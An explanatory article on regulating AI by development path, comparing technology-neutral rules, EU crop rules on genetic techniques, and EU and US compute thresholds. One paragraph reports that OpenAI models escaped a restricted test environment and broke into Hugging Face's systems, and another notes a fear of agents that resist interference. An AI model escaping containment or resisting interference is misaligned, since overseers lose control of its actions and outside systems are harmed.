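# Regulating AI by development path: rules that disfavour very large training runs and other routes to advanced AI

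## What it means to regulate one way of building AI

A government that wants to limit the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) can set a standard that every AI system must meet, however its developer built it, such as a ban on helping users make nerve agents. Or it can treat one way of building AI worse than the rest, for instance by requiring a licence for very large training runs and leaving smaller ones alone. Most technology law aims, at least in name, to treat all methods alike. For AI, though, legislators and researchers have drafted reporting duties, caps and bans that apply to a method of development, whether or not the finished system has harmed anyone.

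A development path is a way of making AI more capable, such as doing larger training runs, improving algorithms, using more computation when the system is used, or combining smaller systems. Developers can reach similar capabilities by different paths, so a rule that burdens one path gives them a reason to move to another. That move benefits the public only if the new path is less dangerous.

### Neutral and non-neutral rules

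A technology-neutral rule governs an activity or its results, whatever technical method people use. A non-neutral rule treats one technical method better or worse than others that may reach the same result. Wang, Selbst and colleagues (2026) make the same distinction in *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation*, separating rules for activities and their consequences from rules for particular technical implementations.

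Montgomery County, Maryland, regulates leaf blowers with both kinds of rule. Its web page *Gas-powered Leaf Blower Noise Complaints* lists a neutral rule that no leaf blower may exceed 70 decibels at a distance of 50 feet. It also lists a non-neutral rule, a ban on gas-powered blowers, which applies even to those quiet enough to meet the noise limit.

A prohibition like this is much easier to police than a noise limit, because an inspector can recognise an engine by sight, without measuring its noise. Washington, D.C. banned the sale and use of gas-powered blowers from January 1, 2022, according to the DC Department of Licensing and Consumer Protection's *Leaf Blower Regulations*. A notice reproduced by the City of West Linn, Oregon, explains that the District's earlier law required noise readings, whereas under the ban anyone who sees a gas-powered blower in use can report it.

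Older writing on regulation mostly concerns rules that require a particular method, such as fitting a certain filter. The AI rules discussed here mostly penalise one method and leave the others open. Officials therefore need to know only that one path is worse than its alternatives, not which path is best, and developers have more ways to avoid the penalty.

### The case for neutrality

Almada's *Technology neutrality in European Union digital regulation* calls neutrality a popular slogan of European lawmaking and finds it in the European Commission's drafting guidelines. GDPR.eu's *Recital 15 Technology neutrality* reproduces one reason for it from the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's privacy law. If protection depended on the techniques in use, people could get round it by changing technique. European rules on genetically modified crops are a standard example of this problem,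 because they pushed seed producers towards other ways of altering plants.

Supporters also expect neutral laws to last longer. For example, the US Copyright Act of 1976 protects works in any medium "now known or later developed", so that Congress would not have to amend it for each new recording format. And supporters think it is fair to apply the same rule to products that do the same harm.

Another worry is that officials will pick winners. Kamecke and Koerber (2008), writing about European telecommunications law, argue that the market, not the state, should decide which technologies succeed. Maxwell and Bourreau (2015), in *Technology Neutrality in Internet, Telecoms and Data Protection Regulation*, add that a rule that specifies a technology goes out of date, shuts out rival solutions and invites powerful firms to lobby for their own. They also argue that the faster a market changes,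 the more likely the regulator is to choose badly.

These arguments have carried over to AI. Dickinson's *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) argues that laws made in fear of a new technology entrench incumbents and replace general principles with brittle special rules. Dickinson would leave more decisions to courts, case by case. *As Congress Releases the AI Regulatory Hounds, A Reminder* (2025), from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank that favours free markets, goes further and argues that neither the states nor Congress should regulate AI as such.

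The claim that technology-neutral laws last longer is weaker than it sounds. *Governing rapid technological change* (2025), a Policy Delphi study comparing expert judgments on the future of European AI governance, concludes that a law's durability depends mainly on whether policymakers stay committed to enforcing it, and less on neutral drafting. That is expert opinion and not a count of which laws survived, but it fits the trade-off that Koops's *Should ICT Regulation Be Technology-Neutral?* (2006) described earlier: abstract wording helps a law outlive today's technology but makes it somewhat less certain what the law requires now.

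A hands-off state does not guarantee that the best technology wins. Klinger, Mateos-Garcia and Statholoupoulos (2022) point out in *A narrowing of AI research?* that technological change has a direction as well as a rate, and that accidents can lock in an inferior design. Early military demand, for example, fixed nuclear power on a type of reactor less suited to civilian use. In a large collection of AI papers, they found that the diversity of topics had stagnated and that research involving private companies tended to be narrower than academic research. These findings support keeping several AI paths open, but they do not show that the dominant path is the dangerous one, which would be needed to justify a rule against it.

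### Greenberg's objections to neutrality

In *Rethinking Technology Neutrality*, a 2016 article on American copyright law, Greenberg argues that technology neutrality often defeats its own purposes. Greenberg identifies four problems with it, which Linford calls prediction, penumbra, perspective and pretense in a reply, *Improving Technology Neutrality through Compulsory Licensing* (2016).

A legislature that extends a rule to all future technologies cannot predict the drawbacks of doing so. The Congress of 1976, for example, could hardly have weighed the effect of copyright on the internet.

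The legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart called the doubtful cases at a rule's edge its penumbra. For example, it is unclear whether "no vehicles in the park" covers an ambulance or a baby stroller, and the same doubt can arise with each new machine. "No skateboards in the park" leaves less to argue about. Greenberg thinks the penumbra of a technology-neutral law grows as the law ages, partly because legislators assume that such a law needs no updating.

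The problem of perspective is that judges can look either at how a technology works or at what it delivers. Aereo, a company that sent broadcast television to its customers, assigned each subscriber a separate tiny antenna. In 2014 a majority of the US Supreme Court held that Aereo had infringed copyright, because what customers received resembled a cable service. Justice Antonin Scalia focused on the antennas and dissented, because each transmission went to a single customer, who controlled it.

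The final problem, pretense, is that any neutral rule takes the technologies its drafters knew as its baseline, so it can protect the businesses built on those technologies against newcomers.

Greenberg's alternative, "technological discrimination", would have Congress legislate for known categories of technology and leave courts and agencies to decide whether an innovation belongs in one. Linford accepts much of Greenberg's diagnosis but doubts this solution, because someone must still decide whether a Segway is a skateboard, and a law with many categories creates many borderline cases. Linford also rejects the charge of pretense, because Congress chose broad coverage on purpose and a rule can apply equally to every technology without being free of value judgments. Greenberg's argument rests on one statute. It is enough to remove the presumption that neutral drafting is always better, but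 it does not show that any particular non-neutral rule is good.

### How developers make a model

An AI model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters, in a fixed arrangement. Training adjusts these numbers. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) defines training compute as the total number of operations used in training. The usual unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, which is a single arithmetic step such as an addition or multiplication.

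The work begins with pretraining. For a language model, the developer has the model predict missing or upcoming words in a very large amount of text. After each batch, the training program adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce the errors. Nobody has to label the text, because it already contains the answers. As Wang and colleagues explain, the model builds an internal representation that is useful for many tasks it wasn't specifically trained for.

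Post-training then adapts the model. In fine-tuning, the developer continues training the model on a smaller set of chosen examples. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a task, a person or a program scores the attempt, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The task may require a single answer or a long series of actions, such as finding and repairing a fault in a large piece of software.

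Heim and Koessler reported in 2024 that fine-tuning usually took about 1% as much compute as pretraining, and about 14% in the largest case they knew of. But they cited estimates that improvements after pretraining can improve a model as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute, so a small share of the compute could make a large difference to what a model can do. They wrote this before developers began using much more reinforcement learning to train reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering.

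After training, a model's parameters normally stay fixed, but producing each answer takes more computation, called inference compute. A developer can use more of it by letting the model reason for longer, or by calling the model many times on parts of one problem.

### From parameters to chips

For a language model, a short formula gives the approximate training compute:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

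A token is a word or a piece of one. The 6 comes from the arithmetic of training. To process a token, the computer performs roughly one multiplication and one addition for each parameter, which makes two operations. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about twice as many again, or four. (Some models use only part of their parameters for any given token, and then only that part counts.)

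For a model with 70 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens of text, the formula gives 6 × (7 × 10^10) × (1.5 × 10^13), or about 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP. Doubling either the parameters or the tokens doubles the total. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* says that a model with about a billion parameters and a substantial dataset would typically pass 10^23 FLOP, a level used in the European Commission's guidelines. By the formula, such a model would need about 17 trillion tokens to reach that level, so a "substantial" dataset here has to be a very large one.

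Numbers of this size mean little until one turns them into machines. The H100, a widely used AI chip made by the American company Nvidia, performs about 10^15 operations a second. A week has about 605,000 seconds, so 16 of these chips complete roughly 10^22 FLOP in a week. According to Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, 16 H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. The rest follows by multiplication:

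| Training compute | H100 chips needed to finish in a week | Approximate price of those chips |
|---|---|---|
| 10^22 FLOP | 16 | $500,000 |
| 10^23 FLOP | 160 | $5 million |
| 10^24 FLOP | 1,600 | $50 million |
| 10^25 FLOP | 16,000 | $500 million |
| 10^26 FLOP | 160,000 | $5 billion |

The 70-billion-parameter model would occupy about 10,000 chips for a week. A developer can use fewer chips by training for longer. For example, 16,000 chips can complete 10^26 FLOP in ten weeks. Real projects also lose time while chips wait for data, and developers can rent chips instead of buying them, so the table gives orders of magnitude rather than budgets. It still shows why regulators find large runs easy to spot, since the machines for 10^22 FLOP could fit in a small office, whereas 10^26 FLOP takes an industrial site or a very long time.

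Counting compute is less simple than the formula suggests, because proposals differ on what to include. Heim and Koessler would count pretraining alone, partly because downstream developers may fine-tune the same model repeatedly. *Keep the Future Human* (2023), a proposal to close off the route to superintelligence, would also count fine-tuning and, for a model that learned from a larger model's output, the compute that went into the larger model. A small model can fall below a limit under one method and above it under another, so even specific rules have borderline cases, as Linford warned.

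### Paths and instruments

Lawmakers have most often singled out larger training runs. Another path is reinforcement learning for long tasks, which some researchers fear could produce agents that plan over months or years and resist interference. Narrow systems, language agents and stepwise scaling attract favourable treatment. A narrow system does one job, such as forecasting the weather. A language agent pursues a goal by calling a language model many times and keeping its plans and memories as readable text, so it may work with a smaller model. Stepwise scaling increases the size of training runs in small increments, with tests in between.

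Governments can favour one path over another in several ways. The mildest is a reporting duty, which lets the developer go ahead but requires it to tell an authority what it is doing. *Keep the Future Human*, for example, proposes that companies register every training run above 10^25 FLOP with a US agency. Liability rules apply after harm has occurred, when a court orders the developer to pay for it. They disfavour a method if people harmed by systems built that way have less to prove than other victims.

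Taxes and subsidies change the price of a development path in advance. *Choices in Regulatory Program Design and Enforcement* (2020) notes that these market-based tools let firms choose both how to comply and how much. A company facing a tax on training compute could still train an enormous model if it thought the model was worth the cost.

Licences take that choice away, since a developer must have permission before it starts. The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues would require approval and monitoring for training runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP. It would prohibit runs above 10^24 FLOP, a limit called a compute cap. A ban on a method can go further and forbid it at any scale. This order of severity is only rough, because a high enough tax, or a licensing office that rejects every application, stops a project as surely as a ban does.

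### When a method can stand in for danger

All of these instruments depend on a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for danger. The central question is when a development method is a good enough proxy to justify singling it out.

A compute threshold resembles a speed limit. According to *The Patterns of Digital Deception* (2024), most drivers would prefer a posted limit to a ban on driving at an "unreasonable" speed, because they can tell in advance whether they are complying. But a posted limit also catches a driver doing no harm on an empty road and misses one going too fast for the fog. Wang and colleagues find that compute thresholds have the same two problems, since they could cover harmless climate models and miss a system that spreads misinformation but took little compute to train.

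*Management-Based Regulation* (Coglianese and Lazer, 2003) argues that, in general, officials should regulate results when they can measure them cheaply, and methods when firms work in similar ways and their technology is stable. Where neither condition holds, the case is strongest for making firms analyse their own hazards and plan for them, as US food-safety rules have required of meat processors since the 1990s.

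Advanced AI fits that last description fairly well. Evaluators struggle to measure dangerous abilities, and the methods keep changing. This test therefore counts against a rule that targets a method, though a compute threshold can still decide which firms must do the planning. Heim and Koessler defend it in roughly that role. They consider training compute a useful first filter because developers can estimate it before a run begins and outsiders can verify it, but they call it a crude proxy for ability and a cruder one for risk. They would not generally use it to decide which safeguards a model ultimately needs.

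Reporting rules can use a cruder proxy for danger than caps or bans can, because their mistakes do less harm. If a reporting threshold catches a harmless model, the developer has to fill in some forms. A cap that catches the same model prevents it from being built, and a cap that misses a dangerous path may give the public false confidence. Caps and bans therefore need much better evidence that the method is linked to the danger.

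Some harms, however, leave no time to measure results. Maxwell and Bourreau generally favour neutral standards but make an exception where compliance is hard to verify and the risk is high, as with nuclear power plants. Wang and colleagues would accept a technical proxy as a last resort, on three conditions: neutral regulation is demonstrably impractical; the risk is severe, plausible and attributable to the technology; and the rule's benefits exceed its harms. Their main candidate is catastrophic risk from AI, which is also the hardest case to assess because regulators have few or no past disasters against which to check whether training compute, or any other feature of a method, is a reliable sign of danger.

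## European rules on genetically modified crops

Wang and colleagues cite seed producers who changed technique in response to European crop rules as a warning to AI lawmakers. European Union (EU) law requires plant breeders to get authorisation if they use certain genetic techniques, but barely regulates those who use older ones. The episode is a useful test of what happens when a law targets a method, although other factors also kept genetically modified crops out of European fields.

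### How the method became the trigger

Breeders can change a plant's DNA in several ways. Recombinant DNA techniques join pieces of genetic material in a laboratory and insert them into the plant. This is called transgenesis if the new gene comes from a species that could not cross with the plant. Conventional mutagenesis exposes seeds to radiation or chemicals, which cause random changes, and breeders keep the useful plants. Gene editing changes the DNA at a chosen place. Its best-known tool is CRISPR, which Emmanuelle Charpentier and Jennifer Doudna described in 2012. Doudna has compared it to a surgical scalpel, while others liken older transgenesis to a blacksmith's hammer (Regnault-Roger, Thibier and Pezzotti, 2026, *Update on Gene Editing in Agriculture in the EU*).

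The main EU law, Directive 2001/18, defines a genetically modified organism (GMO) as one with genetic material altered in a way that does not occur naturally. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment of the Court* (2018) explains that one annex lists recombinant DNA techniques among those that produce a GMO. Another exempts mutagenesis if the breeder uses no recombinant DNA, because lawmakers wanted to spare techniques with "a long safety record". A plant mutated by irradiation is therefore legally a GMO, but the directive imposes no duties on its breeder.

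Breeders without an exemption must submit a risk assessment and obtain authorisation before they release or sell the plant, and must label it. The trade publication Food Online reports that approval can take more than ten years and cost up to €10 million (*The European Parliament Approves The New Legislation On New Genomic Techniques (NGTs)*, 2026).

Under a 1986 federal policy, the Coordinated Framework for Regulation of Biotechnology, US agencies applied existing laws on food, pesticides and plant pests, and focused more on a crop's characteristics than on how it was made. But the method still mattered at the Department of Agriculture, which relied on its powers over plant pests. Those powers covered many modified crops only because developers had used DNA from a microbe that attacks plants. American developers, too, could therefore avoid scrutiny by changing method. In 2011, for example,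 the department concluded that its plant-pest rules did not cover a herbicide-tolerant lawn grass from Scotts Miracle-Gro, because the company had used no such material.

### Perverse innovation

Substitution, the move from a burdened path to an unburdened one, follows from a simple comparison. A breeder gains by switching when:

extra cost of the exempt method + value lost through a poorer result < cost of complying with the rule

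If compliance takes ten years and €10 million, the exempt method can be more profitable even if it is considerably worse. A rule can nearly eliminate a method without making anyone safer, because the effect on public safety depends on how dangerous the substitute is and how many breeders abandon the project instead of switching.

Burk (2015), in *Perverse Innovation*, argues that the European rules led seed producers to develop traits such as herbicide tolerance using radiation and chemicals (mutagenesis) instead of recombinant DNA. Burk calls such innovation perverse because it complies with the text of a rule but defeats its purpose. Burk adds that if the concern is uncertainty about harm, mutagenesis should create more of it, since it makes many unpredictable changes throughout the plant's genes.

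Other industries do the same. *Dan Burk on Perverse Innovation* (2016), a summary of Burk's later article, mentions Aereo's tiny antennas and Chrysler's PT Cruiser, a car whose dimensions let it qualify as a light truck under American environmental rules.

Burk does not recommend trying to close every loophole, which is probably futile. A regulator could instead borrow from patent law, applying a rule to known or trivial workarounds and allowing new ones. Patents give companies a reason to "invent around" a rival's invention, and they sometimes find something better. Courts limit this with the doctrine of equivalents, under which swapping one part of an invention for a known substitute still counts as infringement.

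That test does not fit the crop case well. Mutagenesis was certainly a known substitute, but EU lawmakers had deliberately exempted it by name. Whether breeders who used it defeated the law's purpose depends on whether mutagenic crops are as risky as the GMO crops they replaced, and there is little evidence on that. Burk reports that some mutagenic crops had to leave the market because they contained higher levels of natural toxins, such as cyanide, but does not name the crops. The French court that referred the 2018 case to the EU's judges said that breeders had used conventional mutagenesis methods for decades without creating identified risks. Burk also finds little scientific evidence that GMO crops are dangerous. If both kinds of crop are fairly safe, substitution mainly wasted money and lost useful plants.

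### What the rule did, and what shoppers did

Burk says that in the two decades before 2015, the EU approved only one application to plant a GMO crop. Few people dispute that cultivation has been tiny, but there is disagreement about the cause. *Lawsuit filed with European Court of Justice against new genetic engineering regulation*, by the anti-GMO campaign group GMWatch, attributes it to consumer and market opposition. GMWatch has an interest in that explanation, but Burk also says that European shoppers avoid these foods.

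The number of approvals doesn't show whether EU rules or weak demand limited the use of genetically modified crops, because a company that expects no buyers has no reason to apply. National governments can also ban cultivation of a crop that the EU has authorised. The labelling rule itself affects demand, since shoppers can use the labels to avoid genetically modified food. The EU imports large amounts of genetically modified soya for animal feed, and meat from animals that ate it needs no GMO label. Consumer resistance has been much less of an obstacle to these imports.

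The resistance spread through trade to countries with more permissive laws. In 2004 Monsanto shelved a herbicide-tolerant wheat intended for North America after farmers warned that buyers in Europe and Japan would reject the grain. American regulators had not blocked the wheat. Weak demand would probably have kept some modified crops out of Europe even under a neutral law.

The evidence that breeders moved to exempt methods is limited, though the claim is often repeated. Burk says they did but gives no count of new varieties before and after the rule, and Wang and colleagues rely on Burk. Breeders were irradiating seeds long before the EU regulated GMOs, so the existence of irradiated crops does little to show that they switched methods. The French court is more specific, saying that after 2001 breeders produced new herbicide-resistant varieties by applying random mutagenesis to plant cells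 in the laboratory and by using newer, directed techniques. Breeders clearly kept developing lightly regulated methods, but nobody has shown how much of that work the law caused.

### The 2018 ruling and the case for caution

In September 2016 Stefan Jansson, a plant biologist at Umeå University in Sweden, ate pasta with gene-edited cabbage from the garden. Garnett and Beck (2018), in *EU law and genetic mutations*, use the meal to introduce a question the directive had left open: whether the exemption for mutagenesis covers editing techniques that barely existed in 2001.

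A French farmers' union, Confédération paysanne, and eight associations had brought the question to court. They wanted France to stop exempting mutagenesis and to ban herbicide-tolerant rapeseed produced with it. The French government replied that the alleged risks came from the way farmers grew the crop, not from the plant, and that directed edits resembled spontaneous mutations.

On July 25, 2018, the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that the exemption covers only methods with a history of conventional use and a long safety record. Edited plants therefore needed authorisation. The court also allowed member states to regulate the exempt methods, within the limits of EU law.

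The judges' reasons are also the best defence of a method-based rule. Directed editing can produce the same effects as inserting a foreign gene, and it produces new varieties much faster and in greater numbers. Living organisms reproduce and cross borders, so a mistake may be irreversible. Speed matters even if no single variety is riskier, because ten times as many varieties with the same small chance of causing harm will on average include ten times as many harmful ones. Regulators also have few finished products to judge when a method is new, whereas they can learn something about an old method from decades of use.

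This argument supports a temporary rule better than a permanent one. A technique can build a safety record only if people use it, and a ten-year approval process discourages its use. The directive contained no procedure for newer forms of mutagenesis to qualify for the exemption.

Defenders can also point out that it is easier to verify which method was used than whether the result is dangerous. This is largely true for transgenic plants, because laboratories can generally detect the foreign DNA. It is not true for many edited plants, where testing the plant cannot show whether its grower broke the law. The Council of the European Union's *Position of the Council at first reading* (2026) acknowledges that no analytical method can distinguish an edit from a natural mutation if both leave the same DNA sequence.

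After 2018 the law, like a speed limit, was both over-inclusive, catching harmless cases, and under-inclusive, missing harmful ones. It required authorisation for an edited plant identical to a natural mutant, but not for an irradiated plant with the herbicide tolerance that worried the French farmers. Wang and colleagues attribute both faults to precise rules in general, not only to rules that name a technology. Montgomery County's 70-decibel limit, for example, is technology-neutral, but it also catches a loud leaf blower that disturbs nobody.

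### The reform of 2026

EU lawmakers adopted Regulation 2026/1388 on June 17, 2026 to relax the rules for plants made by "new genomic techniques". In the regulation, this term means gene editing and the insertion of genes from plants that breeders could also cross conventionally. The law firm Osborne Clarke (2026) describes the change as a move from regulating how a plant is made to regulating its final genetic make-up.

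Breeders can ask the authorities to confirm that an edited plant belongs to category 1, meaning it could also have arisen naturally or by conventional breeding. To qualify, a plant may have any amount of DNA deleted, but each insertion or substitution can involve at most 20 nucleotides, the "letters" of DNA, unless the sequence comes from the breeders' existing gene pool. A plant may have up to 20 changes for each copy of its genome, so a plant with two copies may have 40, and bread wheat, which has six, may have 120. Any one protein-coding sequence may have at most three changes. DNA that a breeder adds and later removes does not count.

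| How the breeder made the plant | EU rules after the 2018 ruling | EU rules from July 17, 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| Radiation or chemicals, by a long-used method | Exempt | Exempt |
| Editing, within the category 1 limits | GMO authorisation | Confirmation of status, then mostly the rules for conventional plants |
| Editing, to make the plant tolerate herbicides | GMO authorisation | GMO authorisation, with adapted requirements |
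| A gene from a species that could not cross with it | GMO authorisation | GMO authorisation |

Some rules still depend on the method. Organic farmers may not use category 1 plants, and sellers must label the seed. The Council of the European Union says herbicide tolerance is excluded from category 1 because it could lead to resistant weeds and heavier spraying, but concedes that this risk arises whatever the breeding technique. A breeder can still produce the same trait by irradiation without a GMO authorisation. The reform therefore preserves the incentive that Burk described for herbicide tolerance, which was one of Burk's examples.

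Critics also object that the new boundary is too permissive. *Carte blanche for a disruptive technology?* (2026), from Testbiotech, a German institute critical of genetic engineering, calls the limit of 20 changes arbitrary and estimates that more than 90% of these plants could reach the market without a mandatory environmental risk assessment. The Council replies that the limits reflect the changes found in nature and in conventional breeding. That makes them a reasonable measure of how unusual a plant is, but not of how dangerous it is. A single deletion can matter more than 30 harmless edits, so EU lawmakers have partly replaced one proxy for risk with another.

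Six member states voted against the regulation and three abstained, according to minutes from the Council of the European Union (2026). It entered into force on July 16, 2026, but the European Commission must still adopt detailed rules, and the old rules apply to edited plants until July 2028. In September Slovakia challenged the regulation before the Court of Justice, and a group including the German organic breeders Dottenfelder Bio-Saat brought a separate case before the EU's General Court, according to GMWatch's *Slovakia and German plant breeders sue the EU over new GMO rules*. Slovakia's prime minister, Robert Fico, said there was no evidence for the EU's assurances of safety, according to TASR's *PM Fico*. The Slovak Academy of Sciences, however, supports the regulation.

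### When the lesson carries over to AI

The crop case supports judging products rather than methods, but this works only if people can test the products. A crop has a known genome and a few known uses, so breeders can grow it in trial fields and chemists can measure its toxins. General-purpose AI is harder to test. Wang and colleagues explain that evaluators can compare a single-task system's predictions with known answers, whereas a general-purpose model has no set task. Evaluators test it on sample problems that often differ from real use, and later fine-tuning or a different prompt can change its behaviour. The weaker these tests are, the less the European example supports the case against AI rules that target a method. But poor tests also make it hard to establish that the method is dangerous.

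Irreversible harm strengthens the case for acting early, as the EU's judges argued about organisms that spread. A company can switch off an AI model that runs only on its own computers, but it cannot recall parameters that thousands of people have downloaded. If release makes the harm permanent, a rule about release addresses it more directly than a rule about training. A limit on training makes more sense if the model could do lasting damage before its developer releases it.

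The analogy also depends on how good the substitutes are. Irradiation can make a plant tolerate a herbicide but cannot give it a chosen gene from a bacterium, so for some crops breeders had no method that was exempt from the rules. A limit on one AI method will be harder to get around where the alternatives are similarly poor, but developers can already replace some training compute with inference compute.

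Large training runs, like gene editing, are easier to police at the laboratory than in the finished product. They are easy to spot only while they are under way. Someone who later obtains the model can count its parameters but cannot tell from them how many tokens it was trained on, and so cannot calculate the training compute.

Finally, lawmakers need to be able to revise the rule as methods change. The EU wrote its exemption in 2001, CRISPR arrived in 2012, and the rules adapted to it will apply from 2028. Plant breeding is slow, so breeders could wait, though the delay did them some harm. AI developers change their methods within months, so a statute that names a specific method needs an expiry date or an agency with the power to update it.

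## Compute thresholds in European and American law

The EU's AI Act of 2024 imposes extra duties on companies that put a general-purpose AI model on the European market if the model took more than 10^25 FLOP to train, and it includes a power to update this threshold. American laws and bills mostly set the threshold at 10^26 FLOP. A developer that crosses either threshold takes on duties such as testing its model and reporting serious incidents, but it may still train larger models.

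A compute threshold can work as a filter that picks out models for closer scrutiny, or as a deterrent that discourages developers from training large models. These aims conflict. A deterrent succeeds only if companies shrink their models to avoid the duties that apply above the threshold, but those smaller models also escape scrutiny, so a filter works best if developers ignore the threshold when they plan their training runs.

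### The European presumption

Under the AI Act's underlying test, a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Officials cannot measure capabilities before the model exists, so lawmakers added a training compute threshold as a proxy. Under the text in the European Commission's *Article 51*, current to July 2026, a model that took more than 10^25 FLOP to train counts as having such capabilities unless its provider shows otherwise.

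A provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of crossing the compute threshold or learning that it will. Because companies reserve chips well in advance, the Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) tell them to estimate total training compute before the main pretraining run starts. The Commission accepts any estimation method that the provider believes is accurate to within 30%. A provider whose estimate falls below the threshold must keep monitoring the actual total.

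The Commission counts nearly all computation that adds to a model's abilities, including fine-tuning and the generation of private training data. If a developer generates 100 training examples and keeps the best ten, it must count the computation used to produce all 100. It may leave out safety tests and failed experiments.

It may also leave out the compute used to train the "parent" model in distillation, in which a smaller model learns from a larger one's output. Suppose a company uses 5 × 10^25 FLOP to train a parent model and then 10^24 FLOP to train a smaller one. The smaller model falls well below the threshold, although it owes much of its ability to a training run that used five times the threshold amount.

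A provider can contest the classification when it notifies the Commission. The European Commission's *Article 52* requires the provider to prove that its model is an exception. It can submit test results, or forecasts of them, to show that the model is less capable than the leading ones. It cannot argue that its safeguards make a highly capable model safe, because the Commission treats safeguards as part of the provider's duties. Those duties apply while the Commission decides.

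The standard for a successful challenge changes over time because the Commission reads "most advanced models" as those leading the field at the time. A model that had no chance of an exemption in 2025 might qualify in 2028 with the same abilities. The Commission can also designate a model below 10^25 FLOP, using criteria such as test results and the number of business users. The threshold therefore places the burden of proof on the provider to show that a model above it is ordinary, and on the Commission to show that a model below it is exceptional.

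Under the EU's AI Act, every provider of a general-purpose model must adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training material, and most must also write technical documentation. Training a model with more than 10^25 FLOP adds duties to evaluate it, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. Free, open-source models above this threshold also lose their exemption from some of the paperwork. Providers do not need permission to train or release a model.

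### Enforcement and the unfinished update

These duties began in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until August 2, 2026. It can now demand documents, test models itself and order a provider to reduce risks or withdraw a model. Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) puts the maximum fine at €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Providers of models already on the market in August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

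The AI Office, the part of the Commission responsible for these rules, sent its first formal requests for information on August 24. Mätzler writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that providers of models with systemic risk received additional questions. Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that by late November the Commission had asked OpenAI and Anthropic for details of recent safety incidents. Campaigners were urging it to go further and, if necessary, to impose fines and remove models from the market.

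The same campaigners want the EU to check providers' figures for training compute, which providers currently declare themselves. Self-declaration fits awkwardly with one of the main arguments for regulating by compute, that outsiders can verify it. The AI Office has little capacity to check the figures. Its safety unit has only about 40 people, according to a New York Times article summarised in Uuk (2026), *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a recommendation of at least 160 staff by 2030 for supervising general-purpose models.

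In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped a restricted test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The Times article describes this as a murky case for enforcement, because the Act generally exempts testing before a model's release. A different compute threshold would not have helped, because officials already knew which company to watch. The difficulty was what the law let them require of it before release.

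The Commission can change the 10^25 figure by a delegated act, a measure that takes effect unless the European Parliament or the member states object. The Act requires it to do so when necessary to keep up with better algorithms or hardware. Bertuzzi (2025) reported that France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to ease the burden on their own companies, and that the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio also supported a revision. An internal note in early 2026 listed the threshold review among the Commission's priorities for the year, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026).

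In April 2026 the Commission had still not committed to changing the threshold, although tens of models were expected to cross it within months (Bertuzzi, 2026, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*). The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that entered into force in July, kept the threshold at 10^25. It postponed the rules for "high-risk" uses of AI and, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), expanded the AI Office's enforcement role. The AI Act has a procedure for updating the threshold, unlike European crop law, which went out of date partly because it had no procedure for admitting new methods. But at the end of July 2026 the Act's text still contained the figure that lawmakers had chosen in 2023.

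### The American versions

President Joe Biden's Executive Order 14110, of October 2023, introduced the threshold of 10^26 operations. Companies had to tell the federal government about training runs above that size, including planned ones, and report their test results and how they protected the model from theft. For models trained mainly on biological data, such as DNA sequences, the order set the threshold at 10^23. President Donald Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

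California's legislature passed a more demanding bill, SB 1047, in 2024. It would have made developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations submit safety plans and take reasonable care to prevent "critical harms", such as mass casualties (Ball and Ramakrishnan 2025, *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*). Critics objected that falling compute prices would bring ordinary models over the threshold, so legislators limited the bill to models whose training compute had also cost at least $100 million.

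Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. He argued that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous.

A year later Newsom signed a milder successor, SB 53, which kept the threshold of 10^26 operations. Companies that train a model above that threshold must publish a report when they release it and tell the state about critical safety incidents. Those companies with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish and follow a safety framework that describes how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks.

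New York's RAISE Act began with a test based on the cost of compute, as SB 1047 did. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 also covered some models distilled from larger ones, unlike the European rule. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December 2025 after agreeing on amendments that brought it closer to California's law, partly by adopting its $500 million revenue test. The act's deadline for reporting a safety incident is 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California.

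US Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced S. 2938 in September 2025. The bill would bar developers from deploying a system trained with more than 10^26 operations unless they take part in a Department of Energy testing programme. The penalty would be at least $1 million a day. Because it makes deployment conditional on taking part, the bill is the closest of the American proposals to a licence. It has no revenue test to exempt small companies.

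The *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, a discussion draft by U.S. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, follows California more closely. It would cover a company that has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations and had revenue above $50 million in the previous year. If its revenue was above $500 million, the company would also have to publish a safety framework. Licensed private auditors would check whether the company complied and whether its safeguards were adequate. The draft also has a section on the "federalization" of state laws on model development.

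| Law or proposal | Training compute above which duties begin | Financial test | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 | None | In force; enforceable since August 2026 |
| Executive Order 14110 | 10^26 | None | Revoked in January 2025 |
| California SB 1047 | 10^26 | Training compute worth at least $100 million | Vetoed in September 2024 |
| California SB 53 | 10^26 | Revenue above $500 million, for the heavier duties | Took effect in January 2026 |
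| New York RAISE Act | 10^26 | Revenue above $500 million | Signed; takes effect in January 2027 |
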